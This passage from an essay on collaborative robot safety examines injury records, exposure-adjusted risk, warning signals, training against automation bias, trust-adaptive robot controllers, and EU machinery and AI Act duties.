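Most of the 41 deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which few designers have tried to make comforting, so friendly design probably doesn't explain many of them. Fear may still protect workers, since a count of deaths leaves out anyone who stayed outside a robot's cell because they were afraid.

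### Injuries that people survived

Injury records give larger numbers. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims. In about 85 per cent of them, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) examines 77 accidents that American employers reported as severe injuries between 2015 and 2022. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

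Suresh and colleagues classed 75.7 per cent of the Ohio injury claims as collaborative based on the type of work, such as assembly, handling materials, inspection or welding, without establishing that the robot was a cobot. The claims also start in 2001, well before most factories had cobots. In 55 per cent of cases the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in another 14 per cent it was. Someone who hurt a hand while loading parts for a conventional welding robot could therefore count as a collaborative case, so the figures aren't a count of cobot injuries.

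Many of the claims also have little to do with whether people watch a moving arm. About a fifth were for overexertion and similar strains, for example from lifting parts, and about a tenth were for falls, slips and trips. The robot had no power in at least 202 cases.

The number of claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and technology helped. That is plausible, but they didn't divide the number of claims by the number of robots or the hours people worked near them. For the same reason, the large share of collaborative cases doesn't show that collaborative work is more dangerous than other work with robots.

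### What the records leave out

None of these counts can show whether comfort made people careless. The people in the fatality census died, so they can't be asked what they noticed, and officials compile its descriptions from sources such as death certificates, medical examiners' reports and news stories. The Ohio descriptions are only one to three sentences long. In one, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel moved and ran over his hand. The reviewers could tell that the vehicle was mobile, powered and not in a cage, but not whether he had forgotten that it might move, believed it would detect him, or was in a hurry.

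The same problem arises with the worker who entered the die-casting cell in 1984. An investigator can establish that the power was on, but the physical evidence would be the same whether the worker took a calculated risk, had grown complacent or trusted the robot too much.

Injuries that fear may have caused are also hard to identify in the records. In 165 of the Ohio claims, a worker struck against an object or piece of equipment. This category generally covers injuries in which the person's own movement causes the impact, so it would include both someone who jerked away from a robot arm and hit a steel frame and someone who stood up under a parked arm and banged their head. Nobody can tell these cases apart unless the description mentions a fright.

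*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* concludes that the severe-injury reports need more structured and detailed descriptions. Investigators could ask injured workers whether they knew the arm could move, what they were looking at, and how often they had done the same thing without harm. Even then, the workers may not remember accurately, and may have reason to deny taking a risk.

### Hours beside a robot

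Accident counts also can't show whether cobots are safer than fenced robots unless we know how long people spend near each. Suppose a company has 100 of each kind. If technicians spend 20 hours a year inside each fenced cell and a worker spends 1,500 hours a year at a bench with each cobot, people spend 75 times as long near the cobots.

| | Hours near robots in a year | Injuries | Injuries per 1,000 hours |
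|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fenced robots | 2,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 cobots | 150,000 | 15 | 0.1 |

The cobots injure more than seven times as many people, but an hour beside one is ten times safer than an hour inside a fenced cell. Total harm also depends on how severe the injuries are. If each injury from a fenced robot leads to an average of 10,000 lost minutes of work and each cobot injury leads to 500, the fenced robots cause 20,000 lost minutes a year and the cobots 7,500. A worker deciding whether to lean in should care about the risk per hour, while an employer choosing between the two systems should care more about the total harm.

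Figures for how long people work within reach of cobots are hard to find. EU-OSHA cites a 2024 survey in which 10 per cent of respondents in European industry reported cobots at their workplace, but this doesn't measure the time each person spends near one. It also cites the International Federation of Robotics, which reports that in most current applications people and cobots share a space but work independently or one after the other. Two factories with the same number of cobots could therefore expose their workers to very different risks.

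The American deaths are hard to interpret for a similar reason. There were nine in each five-year period from 1998 to 2017, except 2008–2012, when there were seven. Meanwhile, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If American workplaces followed the same trend, deaths per robot probably fell. But better fences, less dangerous tasks or less time inside the cells could each explain that drop, whether or not workers became less afraid.

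To look for complacency, researchers would also need to know how long each injured person had worked beside the robot. Suppose 3 of the 15 cobot injuries happened to people in their first month, who worked 10,000 of the hours, and the other 12 to people with more experience, who worked 140,000. Beginners would have 0.3 injuries per 1,000 hours, more than three times the rate of experienced workers. But a manager who read only the accident reports might blame complacency, because experienced workers would account for four fifths of the injuries.

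Experienced workers could still be complacent in this example, because their skill might prevent more injuries than their inattention causes. Careless people might also leave or move to other jobs after an early injury, which would make the remaining workers look safer. A better comparison would follow the same people from their first day beside the arm and record near misses and skipped checks as well as injuries.

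## How can a robot be less distressing without making people careless?

Employers have to choose robots before any study has followed workers long enough to show whether comfort makes them careless. They can still avoid much of the risk by favouring changes that give people a good reason to be calm, such as making sure a blade can't reach them or making the robot's movements easier to anticipate.

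### Make the robot less dangerous first

For the worker at the bench, this means covering the blade before considering the arm's face. In the earlier example she lost 240 minutes a year, half to blows and half to cuts. A cover that prevented nine cuts in ten would reduce the total to 132 minutes, and she would have to touch the arm over 80 per cent more often to lose as much time as before. If engineers also slowed the arm enough to halve the harm from blows, she would lose 72 minutes, and she would have to touch the arm more than three times as often to lose the original 240.

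Safer machines often work less well. *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems* (Guertler, Amin and colleagues, 2022; a companion to the New South Wales report on cobot risks) describes a mode in which a robot arm yields when someone pushes it. One user said this made it feel "like a little puppy rather than a rigid arm", but the arm also worked less precisely. The user worried that operators might suffer from caring about a machine.

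Sometimes the safest choice is to keep people and robots apart. Installers told Guertler and colleagues that extra sensors don't make a conventional industrial robot suitable for working close to people, because it still carries heavier loads at higher speeds than a cobot. Some suppliers had advised customers to put a fence around their cobot or not to buy a cobot at all.

### Match the robot's looks to what it can do

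EU-OSHA's *Advanced robotics and automation*, a 2022 policy brief, recommends leaving out humanlike features that don't help with the task. It advises giving a robot eyes or ears only if it can process what people would expect it to see or hear. Otherwise, a worker who sees eyes on a robot arm may assume that it has noticed her hand.

This rule would remove the smiling face from the bench but keep some humanlike features. Humanlike movement could stay, since people in an experiment cited in the brief responded faster and more accurately to an arm that moved like a human one. Eyes that correctly show where the arm will go next could also stay, although workers who rely on them will react later when the eyes are wrong.

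This approach sacrifices some comfort. Guertler and colleagues cite a case study in which the eyes on Baxter's screen made people much more comfortable working close to it. They conclude that designers have to balance how safe a robot feels with how safe it is. But in their advice on grippers, they list a human-friendly appearance alongside blunt corners and soft padding, as if all three reduced physical hazards.

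A robot's fixed appearance can't reflect a hazard that changes. The same arm might carry tissues in the morning and hot bolts in the afternoon, so it makes more sense to mark the tool than the arm. A brightly coloured blade housing, for example, would warn the worker only when the blade was attached.

A designer could go further and make dangerous robots look frightening. Suppose a menacing mask on the original arm stopped the worker from ever touching it, saving her 240 minutes a year. If the mask also made her nervous enough to spoil one extra part in every hundred, she would lose 10,000 minutes to rework, as in the earlier example. These figures are invented, but they show how fear can waste far more time than it saves. She also couldn't tell from the mask when the blade was about to move.

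### Why constant alarms stop working

A signal is useful only if it distinguishes dangerous moments from harmless ones. Suppose the arm makes 1,000 movements a shift, and 20 of them bring the blade within the worker's reach. If a buzzer sounds at every movement and she pauses for three seconds each time, she loses 50 minutes a shift, and 98 per cent of her pauses are unnecessary. She will soon learn to ignore the buzzer. If it sounds for the 20 dangerous movements and for 20 others by mistake, she loses only two minutes, and half of her pauses are useful.

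The smoke-detector principle can justify many false alarms when an injury would be serious, but only as long as people keep responding to them. When false alarms are frequent, people get used to the sound and learn that it rarely signals danger. Several alarms at once can also hide the important one. EU-OSHA warns that too much information may stop workers from picking out what is critical.

Like the warning lamp, a selective buzzer becomes dangerous if it fails and the worker takes its silence to mean the arm is safe. Engineers can reduce this danger by signaling safety instead, with a green lamp that lights only while the arm has no power. A failed bulb then looks like a warning to stay out. The lamp must get its signal from the power circuit, because a lamp driven by the controller's commands could light while the arm is still live.

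### Do people check more after they have seen a failure?

Guertler and colleagues' first design principle is to understand what a cobot can and can't do. If the glass-factory cobot stopped only on contact, this would have helped the operators who thought it was aware of them. An instructor could demonstrate the limit by letting the arm hit a foam hand before it stops. Visitors and temporary staff need the same lesson but are the most likely to miss it.

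Knowing a robot's limits may not be enough to prevent overtrust, because people stop checking machines that they know can fail. Trials with simulated control rooms suggest that experiencing a failure helps more than knowing one is possible. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had met rare wrong diagnoses during training checked the software's advice more thoroughly afterwards, but they still didn't check everything they should have.

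Training can also leave people unprepared for failures it didn't include. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people on automation that worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults, or missed them, and tested everyone a week later. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had apparently learned that the system could miss a fault, but not that it could misdiagnose one. The training had also given the groups different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the test.

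This suggests that a worker who has seen a robot arm's scanner miss someone may still not expect the arm to restart without warning. An instructor would need to demonstrate each important kind of failure and repeat the demonstrations from time to time.

Seeing failures can also put people off a useful system. Dzindolet and colleagues found in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) that people who had watched a decision aid make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, including when they shouldn't have. In the simulated office evacuation, a single detour also put most people off following the robot.

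Employers therefore need to judge this kind of training by whether workers check the guard when it matters and still use the robot when it works, not by whether they trust the robot more or less afterwards. Nobody was near a blade in the control-room simulation trials, so their results may not carry over to a bench. EU-OSHA encourages training about automation bias but says in its brief that concrete strategies against it are "not yet developed". That seems a little too pessimistic given Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's result, though one experiment with 24 people is hardly enough to design a national training programme.

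### Safeguards that don't need anyone to watch

Because training wears off, the worker needs protection on the days when she isn't paying attention. Guertler and colleagues summarise what ISO/TS 15066, the earlier document on collaborative robots, required:

- Functions that limit the robot's force or speed must stay active whenever the protection depends on them.
- Nobody should be able to change the safety settings by accident or without authority.
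- An operator must be able to stop the robot with a single action or have a clear way out.
- After a fault in a safety-related part, the robot must not restart until someone resets it deliberately from outside the shared workspace.

The last rule deals with one of the hazards that fear misses, a machine that looks harmless because it has stopped.

Engineers can also duplicate a safeguard. If one scanner misses 1 approach in 1,000 and a second scanner fails independently at the same rate, both will miss 1 approach in a million. But if dust blocks both at once on 1 approach in 10,000, together they will miss about a hundred times as many. This is why Guertler and colleagues recommend pairing components that are not identical. A pressure-sensitive floor mat, for example, would still work when dust blocked the scanner.

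These measures cost money and sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily. Cameras can also make workers feel that their employer is watching them, which replaces one source of stress with another.

### A robot that lets trusting workers come closer

The problem is much harder in a plant that recycles electronic waste. *Socially adaptive cognitive architecture for human-robot collaboration in industrial settings* (Freire, Guerrero-Rosado and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a worker and a robot arm take turns dismantling lamps, computers, microwaves and screens. The arm's tools include a screwdriver and a cutting device. A camera identifies the worker by a code on their helmet, and the system looks up their trust in robots, as measured by a questionnaire they filled in beforehand.

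In the pilot tests, the arm stopped when a worker with high trust came within 0.70 m or a worker with low trust came within 1.70 m. It also moved faster for workers with high trust. Freire and colleagues did not tell workers about the change in speed because they thought it wouldn't interfere with anyone's work.

This arm moves faster when it lets people come closer, but it should normally move more slowly. With the walking speed, reaction time and brakes from the earlier example of separation monitoring, 0.70 m is enough, before any margin, for an arm moving at up to about 1 m/s, and 1.70 m is enough for one moving at about 2.3 m/s. Freire and colleagues report no speeds, so even the faster setting may have been slow enough for the shorter distance.

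The trust score also measures an attitude, not knowledge of the robot. The executive who said that nobody had to worry about the risks with cobots would presumably score highly, despite never having owned one. Suppose one worker wrongly believes that the arm can see her hand, and a colleague knows that it can't. The first worker may well score higher and so get a faster arm and a metre less room. If the camera recognises both workers but the arm is slow to stop, the extra metre gives the colleague about 0.6 seconds longer, at walking pace, to notice that it hasn't stopped.

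Overtrust could then lead to more overtrust. The first worker spends months close to a fast arm without an accident, becomes more confident, and reports more trust on the next questionnaire. The system then lets her come even closer. In Freire and colleagues' version, the questionnaire score stays mostly fixed, so this would happen only if the employer updated it. But workers might exaggerate their trust from the start, because an arm that stops at 1.70 m will interrupt their work more often.

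Freire and colleagues' system addresses some of these objections. It keeps a minimum distance that follows international safety requirements, however much a worker trusts the robot. When someone crosses their personal limit, the arm stops immediately and a tablet shows how far away to stay. The arm resumes once they step back. Workers can also stop it at any time with a gesture, and the system can increase the distance when the arm picks up a dangerous tool. Freire and colleagues present these measures as working in addition to the robot's certified protections.

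They could also reply that everyone gets the minimum necessary protection and wary workers get more, so trust never removes protection that a worker needs. This is a good reply if the minimum is safe at the arm's highest speed and the sensors are reliable enough to enforce it. Guertler and colleagues caution that the cheap cameras commonly used in research often lack safety certification, so researchers back them up with laser scanners.

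The pilots don't show whether wary workers felt calmer or trusting ones became careless. Freire and colleagues assessed them qualitatively and left measures of performance, workload and user experience to future studies. The pilots also had no comparison with an arm that kept the same distance from everyone.

A safer version would keep the extra room for wary workers but set the robot's speed by distance and tool, using the same rule for everyone. It would also tell workers which setting they had. EU-OSHA's brief notes that workers may feel a loss of control when a robot adapts to them without telling them. An employer who wanted to let any worker get closer to the robot would do better to test what that worker knows about its sensors than to rely on a trust score.

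### Letting people set their own limits

*User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022) proposes a more detailed way to personalise a robot. Users watch or demonstrate movements and label them safe, risky or unsafe. Software learns from the labels which movements to avoid, and engineers combine this personal filter with the standard safety limits. For example, someone could label different ways for a robot to toss them an object. The robot would then avoid throws that this person considers unsafe, even those the standard limits allow.

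If the robot has to satisfy both the standard and the user's preferences, those preferences can only make it more cautious than the standard requires. This protects people from their own overconfidence better than a trust score that can also raise the robot's speed. Labels also contain more information than a single score, since a person may be happy for a robot arm to wipe a table but not to pour hot water.

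The risk comes from updating the filter. Prabhakar and Billard expect people to tolerate more risk as they become familiar with a robot, and they suggest asking for new labels near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where opinions are most likely to have shifted. A worker who has got used to the blade would then be asked about the movements that no longer worry her. Each update could remove a little of her original caution from the filter, though the robot could never exceed the standard limits. Engineers must therefore set those limits as if the personal filter didn't exist.

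Prabhakar and Billard argue that a robot that is too cautious also puts users off, just as a slow driver frustrates an impatient passenger. This is plausible, but their concept paper doesn't include a trial. A reasonable compromise would let users relax limits that exist for comfort, such as how fast the arm hands over a cup, but not limits that exist for safety, such as the distance from a blade.

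### When the robot calibrates its own trust

In Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, "trust calibration" for humanoids means something different. The trust is the robot's own confidence that it can operate safely, so a nervous worker and a careless one would leave it unchanged unless they behaved differently. Wen defines it as

*T* = 1 − *P*,

where *P* is the estimated probability of an accident:

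*P* = (1 − e^(−*cq*)) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*m* − *b*))).

Here *m* is the number of different warning signs, *q* is how often they have occurred within a short period, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. In a simulated fall, the robot's foot slips, its torso twists and its centre of mass moves too far to one side. Confidence drops from 0.88 after the first sign to 0.54 after the second and 0.19 after the third. When confidence falls below 0.3, the robot cancels its next step, stretches out its arms to balance and stiffens its stance.

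The formula gives a clear rule for when to act, but its output is not a measured accident rate. Wen built the model from 126 hazardous events in papers, industrial reports and online videos. Slips that ended harmlessly would not count as warning signs in this dataset, so it can't be used to estimate how often a slip leads to a fall. The rule also triggers late in the simulated case, because the robot's centre of mass has already passed its margin of stability when confidence falls below 0.3. Wen describes the simulation as a proof of concept and claims no experimental validation.

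The list of warning signs, which includes a person looking away or reaching in quickly, is the part most relevant to human carelessness. A robot that became more cautious when someone stopped watching would do the opposite of one that gives trusting workers less room. Eight of the 126 events were startle reactions, typically after an abrupt movement or an unexpected restart near an inattentive person. But if the robot always compensated for people's inattention, they might learn to rely on that.

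| | What the robot responds to | What it changes | What limits the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freire and colleagues | Trust reported in a questionnaire | Distance and speed | A minimum distance and an automatic stop | Qualitative pilots |
| Prabhakar and Billard | Movements the user labels as safe, risky or unsafe | Which movements it may make | Standard safety filters | None yet |
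| Wen | Signs of an approaching accident | How cautiously it moves | Ordinary low-level control stays in place | One simulated case |

### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery* by the Federation of European Ergonomics Societies. Some of the regulation's administrative provisions apply earlier. Until then, manufacturers follow the 2006 Machinery Directive, which also requires them to reduce psychological stress.

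The new ergonomics rule, as reproduced by the Italian compliance website Certifico, requires manufacturers to eliminate or minimize an operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress under the intended conditions of use. They must take account of principles including "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and avoiding a pace of work that the machine sets. The Regulation's section on moving parts also covers psychological stress from interacting with a machine, whether people work with it directly or only share its space.

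These duties fall on manufacturers, which under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) include firms that build machines for their own use. An employer that buys a robot arm, fits a blade to it and installs it on a bench may therefore have to meet the requirements itself.

According to a European Parliament summary, the Regulation requires an independent body to assess certain products, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A personal filter like the one Prabhakar and Billard propose could be one of these components if engineers relied on it to keep people out of the blade's reach. The case for including it would be weaker if it only made a certified robot more comfortable to be around.

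Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and stay aware of this tendency. The Act does not require providers to show that people actually avoid the bias. Requiring only that people can stay aware of it is a modest demand, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions didn't prevent it.

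Even this duty will not apply to most factory robots. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, it moved machinery to a part of the Act where the technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly.

Article 14 will still apply to other high-risk systems, but later than lawmakers first planned. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European transport partnership ERTICO, gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products that remain covered. The list includes AI that assigns work according to people's personal traits or monitors their performance. Software that divides tasks between a robot and a worker according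 to the worker's profile might therefore count as high-risk even though the robot arm itself does not.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty of employers who use AI to teach their staff about it. They previously had to ensure that staff understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Workers' right to learn what their robots cannot sense will depend more on machinery and workplace law than on the AI Act.

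### What standards and design guides say

Technical standards cover collisions more fully than states of mind. Tomidei, Guertler and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Design Principles for Safe Human Robot Collaboration* that the standards at the time had only limited coverage of stress, fatigue and lack of concentration. A manufacturer could therefore meet detailed limits on force without learning much about whether workers would keep checking a guard.

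Design guides fill some of the gap. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, treats deception and unnecessary humanlike features as ethical hazards. EU-OSHA's brief warns against both excessive trust and watching a robot so closely that other work suffers. But manufacturers can ignore such advice more easily than a legal requirement.

### Do these duties conflict?

The duties to reduce stress and to keep people alert are compatible under the law, which does not treat fear as necessary for alertness. Article 14 requires people to understand a system and be able to intervene, which they can do calmly, and the Machinery Regulation discourages designs that need long periods of concentration. A manufacturer who left a blade exposed and relied on a worker's fear to keep her safe would have trouble complying with either.

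The Regulation also requires manufacturers to first remove or reduce hazards through design, then add guards and other protection, and only then warn users about what remains. Following this order reduces both stress and the need for vigilance. The order doesn't include giving a robot a friendly face, although a manufacturer might add one to reduce stress and claim to be meeting the ergonomics rule. That choice would be hard to defend if the face led people to misjudge a hazard that a guard could have removed.

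Telling a worker that a scanner has a blind spot may make her more anxious, but leaving it out would expose her to danger. Employers should tell her and show her where to stand, so she can act on the warning.

The hardest cases are jobs that require people to work near a live hazard, such as testing a robot after a repair. Guards can't fully protect them, and the ergonomics rule is meant to avoid hours of close attention. Employers can keep such tasks short, limit the robot to a slow speed, and have a second person hold the emergency stop. The technician then needs to concentrate for ten minutes instead of a whole shift, and doesn't need to be frightened to stay careful for that long.
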